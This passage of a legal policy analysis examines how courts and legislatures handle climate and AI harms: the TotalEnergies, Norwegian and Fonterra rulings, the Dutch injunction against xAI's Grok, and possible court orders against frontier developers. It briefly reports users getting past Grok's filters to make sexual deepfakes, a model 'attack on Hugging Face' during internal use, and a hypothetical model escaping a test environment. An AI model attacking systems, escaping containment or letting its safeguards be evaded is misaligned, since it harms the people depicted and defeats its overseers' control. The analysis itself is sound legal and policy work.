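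Four environmental groups and the City of Paris used this law against the oil and gas company TotalEnergies. The company's plan covered the 34 million tonnes it emitted in 2024 through its own operations and the energy it bought. The plan left out 342 million tonnes of scope 3 emissions, which the company reported elsewhere and said it could not control. On 25 June 2026 the Paris Court of Justice (2026) held that these emissions also result from the company's activities. The judges reasoned that selling oil inevitably leads to someone burning it, and that TotalEnergies influences its customers' emissions when it decides what to invest in. They gave the company six months to add scope 3 emissions to its plan, along with measures to address them.

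The claimants had asked for much more. Their first choice was an order that TotalEnergies cut its oil production, or the emissions linked to it, by 37% between 2010 and 2030, and its gas production, or the emissions linked to that, by 25%. They also wanted it to give up new fields it had not yet decided to invest in. They sought a penalty of 0.01% of its annual turnover for each day of delay, or about $20 million on sales of $200 billion.

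The court refused all of this. It held that parliament had left the choice of measures to companies. Judges can check that a plan contains reasonable, concrete measures that fit the risks, but they cannot write those measures themselves. They also could not make the company meet the 1.5°C limit, because states set that goal for themselves in the Paris Agreement. The court has so far imposed no penalty.

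Asharq Al-Awsat's *TotalEnergies to Appeal French Court Decision Ordering it to Adapt its Business* (2026) overstates the ruling, since TotalEnergies can obey the order without producing less oil. The case returns to court on 21 January 2027, and Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026) offers two predictions of what will follow. The judges may check only whether the new measures satisfy the law, or they may find they cannot assess those measures without comparing them with climate scenarios, which would bring them close to setting a target after all. The first prediction fits the judgment better. La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies announced an appeal on 27 July, but the order applies in the meantime unless another court suspends it.

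The vigilance law covers French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, so it probably doesn't apply to any frontier AI developer. Mistral, the best known in France, is too small. But the court's reasoning could help claimants under a similar law elsewhere. A safety plan that covered a developer's own tests but ignored what customers do with its models would have the same kind of gap as TotalEnergies' plan. The comparison is imperfect, because customers burn nearly all the oil they buy, while very few people use a model to hurt anyone. However, a plan has to identify risks even when the harm is not certain to happen.

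### Norway must reconsider its oil permits

A court can also cancel a permit and make the government reconsider. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court did this for two North Sea oil fields, Breidablikk and Tyrving, and for Yggdrasil, an area with three more fields. All 11 judges agreed that EU environmental assessment rules, which Norway applies, require the government to examine the emissions from burning a field's oil and gas before it approves the field.

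The government did not examine those emissions at first, but it did so later, when it decided to keep the approvals. The court's own summary, Høyesterett's *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), shows that the result depended on whether the later assessment was good enough. Six judges thought it was not, because the government had looked at these fields without adding the emissions from all the others it had already approved. The other five thought the government had corrected its mistake.

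The ruling did not stop any oil production. The oil companies were not parties to the case, so they did not automatically lose their permits, and the energy ministry only has to reconsider the approvals properly. *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Breidablikk and Tyrving are already producing and that Yggdrasil should start next year. Ten days after the judgment, *Energy minister can still develop Norway's oil and gas industry* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that the government could continue to approve fields that were in line with its emissions policy.

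The judges also limited what the ministry must examine. It must estimate how much the emissions will warm the planet, but not what damage that warming will do. It must consider whether the fields are compatible with Norway's climate obligations, but need not measure them against a remaining carbon budget. In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, Green (2026) says the judgment advances open and accountable decision-making in some ways and sets it back in others.

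A court cannot cancel a frontier model's permit, because neither the EU nor the United States requires one. If a legislature created a licensing system, then under the majority's reasoning a regulator would have to consider each new model together with the models it had already approved, and could not dismiss it as a small addition to the danger. Claimants would need to sue early and include the developer in the case. Otherwise they could win, as the Norwegian groups did, while the model stayed in use.

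### xAI may not undress people

In late December 2025 X, Elon Musk's social network, let its users edit photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok. Many used it to make people in photographs appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, demanded on 4 February that xAI and X stop. It won a court order only seven weeks later, on 26 March, because Dutch courts can make temporary orders quickly in urgent cases.

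The Amsterdam District Court (2026) made these orders:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent.
- xAI may not produce, offer or distribute child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands.
- The companies that run X may not offer Grok there while it breaks these bans.
- All three companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

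*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the order as the first binding European injunction against an AI image generator over such content. Each company that disobeys it owes Offlimits €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

On 6 March, xAI's lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make these images. On 9 March, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and obtained a video of him undressing, without any check on whether he had consented. The companies said that nobody could guarantee complete compliance, which the judge found hard to reconcile with their claim that such images were now impossible. They admitted that they had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such prompts are prohibited.

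xAI argued that it should not be penalised for what malicious users do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them.

The ban on undressing real people rests on data protection law, but for child abuse images the judge relied on article 6:162, the provision on proper social conduct that Milieudefensie used against Shell. A Dutch court has therefore applied the social standard of care to a frontier AI developer. The case was unusually easy because xAI agreed that nobody should make these images and disputed only whether it had done enough to prevent them. There would be no such agreement in a case about how much a chatbot may explain about viruses.

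Offlimits (2026) says the ban applies worldwide, but the headnote to the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), limits it to images of people who live in the Netherlands and images made or distributed there. The difference may be small in practice. Grok has no information on where the person in a photograph lives, so the safest way for xAI to comply is to remove the function everywhere. The judge also held that an undressed image of a Dutch resident does damage in the Netherlands even if X distributes it abroad, but refused to rule on images of fictional children outside the country.

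A British case may test whether a court will impose a more intrusive order than the Dutch judge did, who told xAI what to prevent but let it decide how. In July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If the judge specified those safeguards, xAI would no longer be free to choose its own.

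### Terms a company agrees to

A company can also negotiate terms with the government, as Meta did with American states in August 2026. An older Meta settlement shows what can go wrong. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, about misleading privacy promises. It agreed to let an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that time that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data.

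In 2019 the agency accused Facebook of breaking the settlement, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The assessor must now do its own tests instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company complies.

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to safety terms in exchange for the attorneys general of California and Delaware letting it restructure its business. It agreed to keep a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release, and to have its directors ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety. A judge would be unlikely to impose such terms after a negligence trial, because they change who makes decisions inside the company. The main weakness of the agreement is that the committee's members sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so an outsider might never learn that they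 had been too lenient.

### Whether defendants obeyed

The Dutch state only just met the *Urgenda* target. Its 2020 emissions were 24.5% below the 1990 level according to early official figures, and slightly more than 25% below after later revisions. The government had closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam to help meet the target, but the pandemic also reduced traffic and a mild winter reduced heating. Emissions rose again in 2021. The court's order probably made some difference, but the 2020 figure is not enough to tell how much.

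TotalEnergies still has time to complete its plan. The evidence about xAI is mixed. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June 2026. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users got around the filters by describing scenes indirectly, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new limits worked.

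None of this proves that xAI broke the Dutch order, because the order protects people who live in the Netherlands and the women InternetUA names are American. But a filter that fails to protect them would probably fail to protect women in the Netherlands too. No appeal or penalty payment appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The penalty may also be too small to make the companies comply. A company that ignored the order would reach its maximum penalty after 100 days, and the three companies together would owe at most €30 million. InternetUA reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok. Offlimits could ask the court for a higher penalty, but it would need new evidence that Grok still digitally undresses people.

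### Four possible orders

Suppose a court finds that a frontier developer has been careless about catastrophic risks and has to decide what to order. The claimants offer four drafts:

1. Within three months, publish a safety plan for every model that staff or customers use. State which dangerous capabilities you will test for, when you will test, and what you will do if you find them. Then follow the plan.
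2. Give an auditor chosen by the court access to your models, test results and incident records. The auditor will report to the court every six months.
3. Do not offer the public a model that helps with more than 1 in 1,000 requests in a government institute's secret test about making certain viruses.
4. Do not carry out any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations until the court is satisfied that you can contain the resulting model.

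None of the drafts simply orders the developer to be careful, because an American court could not enforce that. In 2018 a federal appeal court threw out an order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not explain what the laboratory had to do. A good order must also avoid giving the company too much detail, which was the Paris court's concern.

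The safety plan comes closest to the order against TotalEnergies. A judge can easily see whether the developer has published a plan and covered each subject, but checking whether the developer follows it is harder, especially if it makes vague promises such as "appropriate" testing. The Paris judges found the gap in TotalEnergies' plan by comparing it with the company's own emissions figures. A judge could likewise compare a safety plan with a developer's reports on its models and past incidents. For example, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened during internal use, so a plan that covered only public releases would be incomplete.

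In California this order would mostly repeat SB 53, except that the claimants, as well as the state, could ask a judge to punish a developer that disobeyed. The order's greater weakness, which SB 53 shares, is that the developer could promise very little.

An outside audit would help with that, and American judges have appointed monitors for technology companies before. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and appointed a lawyer to monitor its compliance with competition law for two years. Apple objected to his fees and his demands to interview executives, but an appeals court let him continue. His task was easier than examining a frontier model would be, because he mainly reviewed policies and staff training.

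The judge would only need to read the auditor's report and decide any disputes about access, which would not require understanding the model. The order should let the auditor run its own tests, because Facebook's first settlement showed that an assessment without them may reveal little. Developers that have promised the White House to hire outside auditors could hardly call the idea impractical. They could still object to the auditor chosen, and few qualified people have no ties to the industry.

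The ban on one capability resembles the Grok order but is harder to write, because a dangerous answer about a virus may look like ordinary biology, while almost anyone can recognise a picture of an undressed person. xAI could also obey by turning off image editing, but a developer cannot turn off a model's knowledge of viruses as easily, and strict filters would also block questions from students and vaccine researchers.

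A numerical limit makes the order clearer and lets the judge check compliance. If a model helps with none of 3,000 varied requests, a statistician can be about 95% confident that it would help with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of the same kind. The institute should run the test. Offlimits showed its video in court, but it would be dangerous to let claimants search for weapon instructions and show them there. Publishing the test requests would let the developer train the model to refuse only those.

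Even a model that passed could be dangerous in the hands of someone persistent. If it helped with exactly 1 in 1,000 requests, and each attempt had an independent chance of success, a person who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting help at least once:

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63

The order would therefore work better if it also required the developer to suspend accounts that kept asking. A San Francisco judge has already ordered OpenAI to keep one dangerous user's account blocked, so this would not be a large step.

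The training pause sets a limit that an auditor can check by counting computing operations, and SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. But a developer could keep improving an existing model through many smaller runs, and the judge would have to decide whether to add them together. It is even less clear when the pause should end, because there is no agreed test that proves a developer can contain a model it has not yet trained.

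Judges dislike orders that could lead to endless disputes about compliance. For that reason, the House of Lords refused in 1997 to make a company keep an unprofitable supermarket open until its lease ended. The climate cases are little help to claimants either. The Paris court would not stop TotalEnergies from developing new fields, and Norway's fields continued to operate after the Supreme Court found their approvals invalid. In its case against OpenAI, Florida has asked for something similar to a pause, but no judge has granted it.

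A shorter, narrower pause would have a better chance. If a model had escaped from a test environment, a judge could order the developer to stop running it until the auditor had found out how it escaped. The developer would know which model to switch off, its computer records would show whether it had obeyed, and the order would end when the auditor reported.

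## How legislatures, federal law and constitutional defences can end a claim

A claim can meet every requirement of tort law and still fail because a legislature abolishes it, federal law overrides it or the Constitution protects the defendant. In August 2026 New Zealand's Parliament abolished a climate claim that was eight months from trial.

### Smith v Fonterra

Mike Smith, a Māori elder with an interest in coastal land, sued seven New Zealand companies in 2019, including the dairy company Fonterra, a steelmaker and several energy firms. Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I* puts their combined share of the country's emissions at about a third. Smith relied on public nuisance, negligence and a proposed new tort of damaging the climate system. He sought court orders rather than money. The first version of his claim asked that each company bring its net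 emissions to zero by 2030. A later version, described in the New Zealand High Court's *Smith v Fonterra Co-operative Group Limited*, asked for gradual cuts to zero by 2075 or, alternatively, an order to end net emissions immediately, which the court could suspend.

The companies asked the courts to strike out the claim, which means rejecting it before trial because it would fail even if the claimant proved all the facts. In 2020 a High Court judge struck out everything except the new tort. He thought an injunction would in effect make the court a regulator, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. In 2021 the Court of Appeal struck out the new tort as well. Travers Smith's *New Zealand Supreme Court releases Smith v Fonterra & Ors decision* quotes the Court of Appeal's view that climate change "calls for a sophisticated regulatory response at a national level".

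In February 2024 the Supreme Court's five judges unanimously restored all three claims, without predicting that Smith would win. They said that courts should be cautious about rejecting a claim over serious harm before hearing the evidence, and that the common law should develop in "the fertile fields of trial" (quoted in Lawyers for Climate Action's *Smith v Fonterra*). Old cases about sewage in rivers suggested that someone who contributes to a shared harm can be liable for part of it. The judges saw no sign that Parliament had displaced tort law in this field, and one environmental statute expressly preserved common-law rights.

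The companies then tried to bring other businesses into the case. They also asked the High Court to treat it as a claim against every New Zealand business that emits much more than an ordinary citizen. A judge refused in April 2025, concerned that the added complexity would overwhelm Smith and that "there would never be a trial" (RNZ, 2025).

### How Parliament ended the case

According to Columbia Law School, the companies had also met ministers in 2024, warned them that the case was creating "material sovereign risk" for investors, and given them a draft amendment to the country's climate law. Justice ministry officials advised in June 2025 against intervening while the case was under way. The government announced a bill anyway in May 2026, and Parliament passed it on 18 August by 67 votes to 53, with the governing parties in favour and the opposition against.

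Under the Act, nobody is liable in tort for the effects of greenhouse gas emissions on the climate, or for damage that climate change then causes. The New Zealand Government's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, mentions Smith's case by name. It covers past and future emissions, rules out damages, injunctions and declarations, and provides no compensation to people whose claims it ends. People can still sue over other effects of burning fuel, such as ash that falls on a neighbour's roof. Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change-related torts* explains that they can also still ask a court to review the government's own climate decisions.

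The government argued that weighing the social and economic effects of cutting emissions is a job for ministers and Parliament. New Zealand already had emissions targets and a trading scheme, and a ruling for Smith could have created, in the bill's words, a "parallel and contradictory regime".

Verfassungsblog's *New Zealand’s Shameful Climate Tort Law* (2026) objects that the Act interferes with a pending case, contradicts official advice and leaves victims of climate change with nobody to sue. It adds that the government was weakening its climate legislation while praising Parliament's control of the subject. The objection about victims is the hardest for the government to answer, because the government's argument was about who should decide how fast emissions fall. The Act also bars claims for compensation, which would not set anyone an emissions limit, and the trading scheme compensates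 nobody.

Smith's request for an immediate end to net emissions also made his case easier to attack. Fonterra published modelling in which such an order eliminated 10,500 jobs and $24.1 billion in revenue. Verfassungsblog calls the assumptions unrealistic, because a court was unlikely to make that order and could have suspended it. AI companies could use the same tactic against the four nonprofits that want a Californian court to block frontier development. A request for a specific test or audit would be much harder to present as a threat to the economy.

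The Labour Party promised to repeal the Act if it won the election of 7 November, but it and its allies won only 58 of the 130 seats. MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, explains that the governing coalition won 65 and needs the support of Opportunity, a small party with seven seats. Even if Opportunity voted with the left for repeal, they would have only half the votes in Parliament. Coalition talks were still going on at the end of November.

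### Could other legislatures do the same?

Bavaria proposed a similar law in Germany on the day New Zealand's government announced its bill. The German law would bar private claims over the climate effects of emissions that a public authority had permitted. The Hamm court rejected RWE's defence that its emissions were permitted when the Peruvian farmer sued, so the law would reverse an important part of the ruling. In the US Congress, the Stop the Climate Shakedowns Act of 2026 would protect energy companies from liability and end pending cases. Linklaters describes the German proposal as at an early stage and the American bill as still in committee. Several US states, including Utah and Tennessee, have passed or considered their own versions.

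After cities sued gun makers over shootings, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, which bars most suits over criminal misuse of guns and required courts to dismiss those already pending. It has exceptions, such as for sellers who knowingly break gun laws. A similar statute for AI would end claims like those over the shootings in Florida and Tumbler Ridge, unless one of its exceptions applied.

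European governments have less freedom to interfere with pending cases. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece for passing a law that decided a dispute in the state's favour while the courts were still hearing it. The Court allows such laws only for compelling reasons of general interest. New Zealand's courts cannot strike down legislation.

### Suncor v Boulder

American oil companies want judges to end climate claims through preemption, the rule by which federal law overrides state law. Congress can write into a statute that the statute overrides state law. Courts can also infer preemption, for example if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law would frustrate Congress's goals.

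The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for part of the cost of dealing with wildfires, floods and heatwaves, alleging that the companies sold fossil fuels while hiding the danger. Colorado's Supreme Court let the case continue in May 2025 by five votes to two, and the US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. The companies asked whether federal law rules out state claims over injuries caused by interstate and international emissions. The justices also asked whether they had the power to hear the case yet, since federal law normally makes them wait for a state court's final judgment.

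The companies say the Clean Air Act overrides Boulder's claims, and the Constitution's structure stops one state from applying its law to pollution from elsewhere. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor quoted by Legal Planet, replies that the Clean Air Act expressly preserves state common law and that paying damages is different from obeying a regulation. He relies heavily on *Silkwood v Kerr-McGee* (1984), a case about a worker contaminated with plutonium. Federal law controlled nuclear safety almost completely, but the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law because it doubted Congress had meant to leave victims without a remedy.

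Eight justices heard the argument on 5 October 2026. Samuel Alito, who owns shares in an oil company, did not take part. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Elena Kagan asked what text or precedent supported the constitutional argument. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people can often sue at home over conduct in another state. Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution. Both liberal and conservative justices asked whether the case had come too early. The companies' lawyer admitted that their only injury so far was the cost of defending themselves.

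The Court had not ruled by early December. The table adapts the outcomes Legal Planet describes and adds what each would probably mean for AI.

| Possible ruling | Effect on Boulder | Effect on state tort claims against AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The Court cannot hear the case yet, or splits 4–4 | The case continues in Colorado | None |
| The Constitution bars the claims | The case ends | Developers could argue that AI risks also cross state borders |
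| The Clean Air Act bars the claims | The case ends, or continues only on deception | Little, unless Congress passes a comparable AI law |
| Colorado cannot apply its law to emissions elsewhere | The deception claims continue | Claims over training in another state become harder |
| Federal law does not bar the claims | The case continues in Colorado | Claimants gain a precedent against preemption |

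A ruling based on the Constitution would be the greatest threat to AI claimants, because it would not depend on any statute. Camacho warns that companies could extend such a ruling to other harms that spread across borders. Even then, the family of a teenager who used ChatGPT at home would have a good answer, because their case resembles an ordinary claim over a product made in one state that injures someone in another, the kind of suit Roberts had in mind. Florida's request to restrict the development of new models would be more vulnerable, since OpenAI could not easily comply in Florida alone.

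### Federal moves against state AI law

Congress has passed no general statute that overrides state AI law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for up to ten years. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws.

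EPIC is right about the executive order, because a president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order. The task force has to persuade a judge that a federal statute or the Constitution overrides the state law. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a binding rule if Congress has authorized it to, but a policy statement is not binding. Colorado's experience suggests that pressure can work without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over the state's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before a judge had decided either case.

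The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. An earlier draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill itself would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve generally applicable law, which should include negligence. In November Trahan proposed changing it to let states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one.

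A law that preserves negligence claims in general might not save every one. In *Geier v American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. The federal car safety statute said that meeting its standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected the claim by five votes to four, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. If the FRONTIER Act gave developers a similar choice about audits, a developer could argue that a jury cannot find it negligent for choosing the cheaper option. This argument is weak unless Congress or an agency decides to give developers such a choice. In 2002, for example, the Supreme Court held that a federal decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not stop a man from suing over his wife's death.

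Without Trahan's change, the bill could also override much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and future claimants would lose the evidence those laws produce. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January, supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

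### Trading liability for certification

Other bills deal with liability directly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some suits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors, who use their models, if the developers publish certain information about those models. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the same year, would instead let people bring product liability claims over AI in federal court. Neither has become law.

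The policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a broader exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. They would remain liable for their own conduct. For example, Ball thinks OpenAI should probably pay if one of its models escapes during testing and defrauds people.

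Ball argues against relying on tort law partly on practical grounds. Most suits end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few rulings that developers could use as guidance. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half the money goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. The record so far supports the first point, since *Garcia* and the related Character.AI cases settled without a trial.

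The exchange would help the public if certifiers demanded more than a court would. They might not, because they would compete for developers' business, and a developer could prefer the most lenient. Ball proposes safeguards against this, including government oversight. But the people who lost their claims would include victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, who can seldom recover much from the criminal. A compensation fund like the vaccine programme would make the protection fairer to them.

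### Section 230

Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, covers only information that someone else provides. A chatbot composes its own answers, so they fit this rule poorly. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, so a developer would have to show that it had no part in creating its own model's words. A developer has a better argument if the chatbot only repeats a web page, or if another user's post caused the harm. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect text generated by AI, but the Court did not decide the point. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have dismissed a claim over a chatbot's own words under Section 230.

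### The First Amendment

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle, since it can protect a company's own words and its users' right to read them. Two older cases about publications show how it might apply. In 1987 a federal appeal court rejected a claim against *Hustler* magazine over the death of a 14-year-old who had apparently tried a dangerous sexual practice it described. The court held that the article did not incite anyone. Ten years later another appeal court let victims' families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. For the purposes of its First Amendment defence, the publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals. An AI developer is unlikely to make a similar concession, so a developer whose model gave a killer instructions would be in a better position than that publisher.

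But a chatbot talks to one person at a time and responds to what that person says, which a magazine cannot do. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of manslaughter after she told her suicidal boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide, and the state's highest court held in 2019 that the First Amendment did not protect her words. A developer would have to explain why it should protect a chatbot that said the same thing. Carter's was a criminal case about one extreme conversation, however, and judges could still protect milder or more ambiguous answers.

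Developers have so far had limited success with the First Amendment defence. In *Garcia*, the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and the case settled before the question was resolved. In a 2024 social media case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether the First Amendment protects choices that a platform leaves to an AI system's own judgment. Her opinion does not bind other courts, and appeal courts have yet to decide the question for chatbots.

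Using both defences is awkward because a developer may want to call the output its own speech under the First Amendment, but must say under Section 230 that the information came from someone else. In 2024 a federal appeal court used this tension against TikTok, whose algorithm had recommended a video of a choking game to a ten-year-old girl who then died trying it. The court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not cover them.

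The First Amendment can also limit what a court orders. Judges rarely ban speech before finding it unlawful, so an order to stop a model from answering certain questions about viruses would face a constitutional challenge, while an order to guard the model's weights against theft would not. Neither defence would help much when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because the claim concerns the intrusion rather than anything the agent wrote.

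### Should judges make AI policy?

Exxon and Suncor argue that allowing Boulder's case would let juries make energy policy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*. AI developers can make the same objection about AI policy. Legislators can consult engineers and compare a rule's effects on hospitals, schools and foreign competitors, and voters can remove them. A jury hears about one injury and sees only the evidence the two sides choose to present.

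Tort law applies to everyone until a legislature says otherwise. Even Ball, who wants to limit developers' liability, calls tort America's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI. A judge who refused to hear a negligence claim because Congress might one day regulate AI would give developers an exemption that no legislature had approved. In Europe, the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive also left national tort law in place. After the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, it is hard to claim that Congress has already chosen to keep the states out, although the vote is not law.

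New Zealand's experience partly supports this reply. Its Supreme Court let a claim go to trial, and Parliament overruled it within three years, so the judges had not taken the decision away from elected politicians. The episode also shows why claimants cannot count on the legislature to be neutral, because the defendants supplied a draft of the law that protected them.

The objection is strongest against an order to halt frontier development, which would affect people worldwide who had no part in the case. It has little force against compensating one family or ordering a developer to carry out a test it has already promised. For generations, courts have decided what reasonable care requires of doctors, railways and drug companies, usually before legislators wrote detailed rules for them.

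A claimant who expects a legislature to intervene has good reason to finish the case quickly. The US Supreme Court held in 1995 that Congress cannot reopen a federal court's final judgment, and New Zealand's Act also does not affect finished cases. Smith had spent seven years on his claim without reaching trial.
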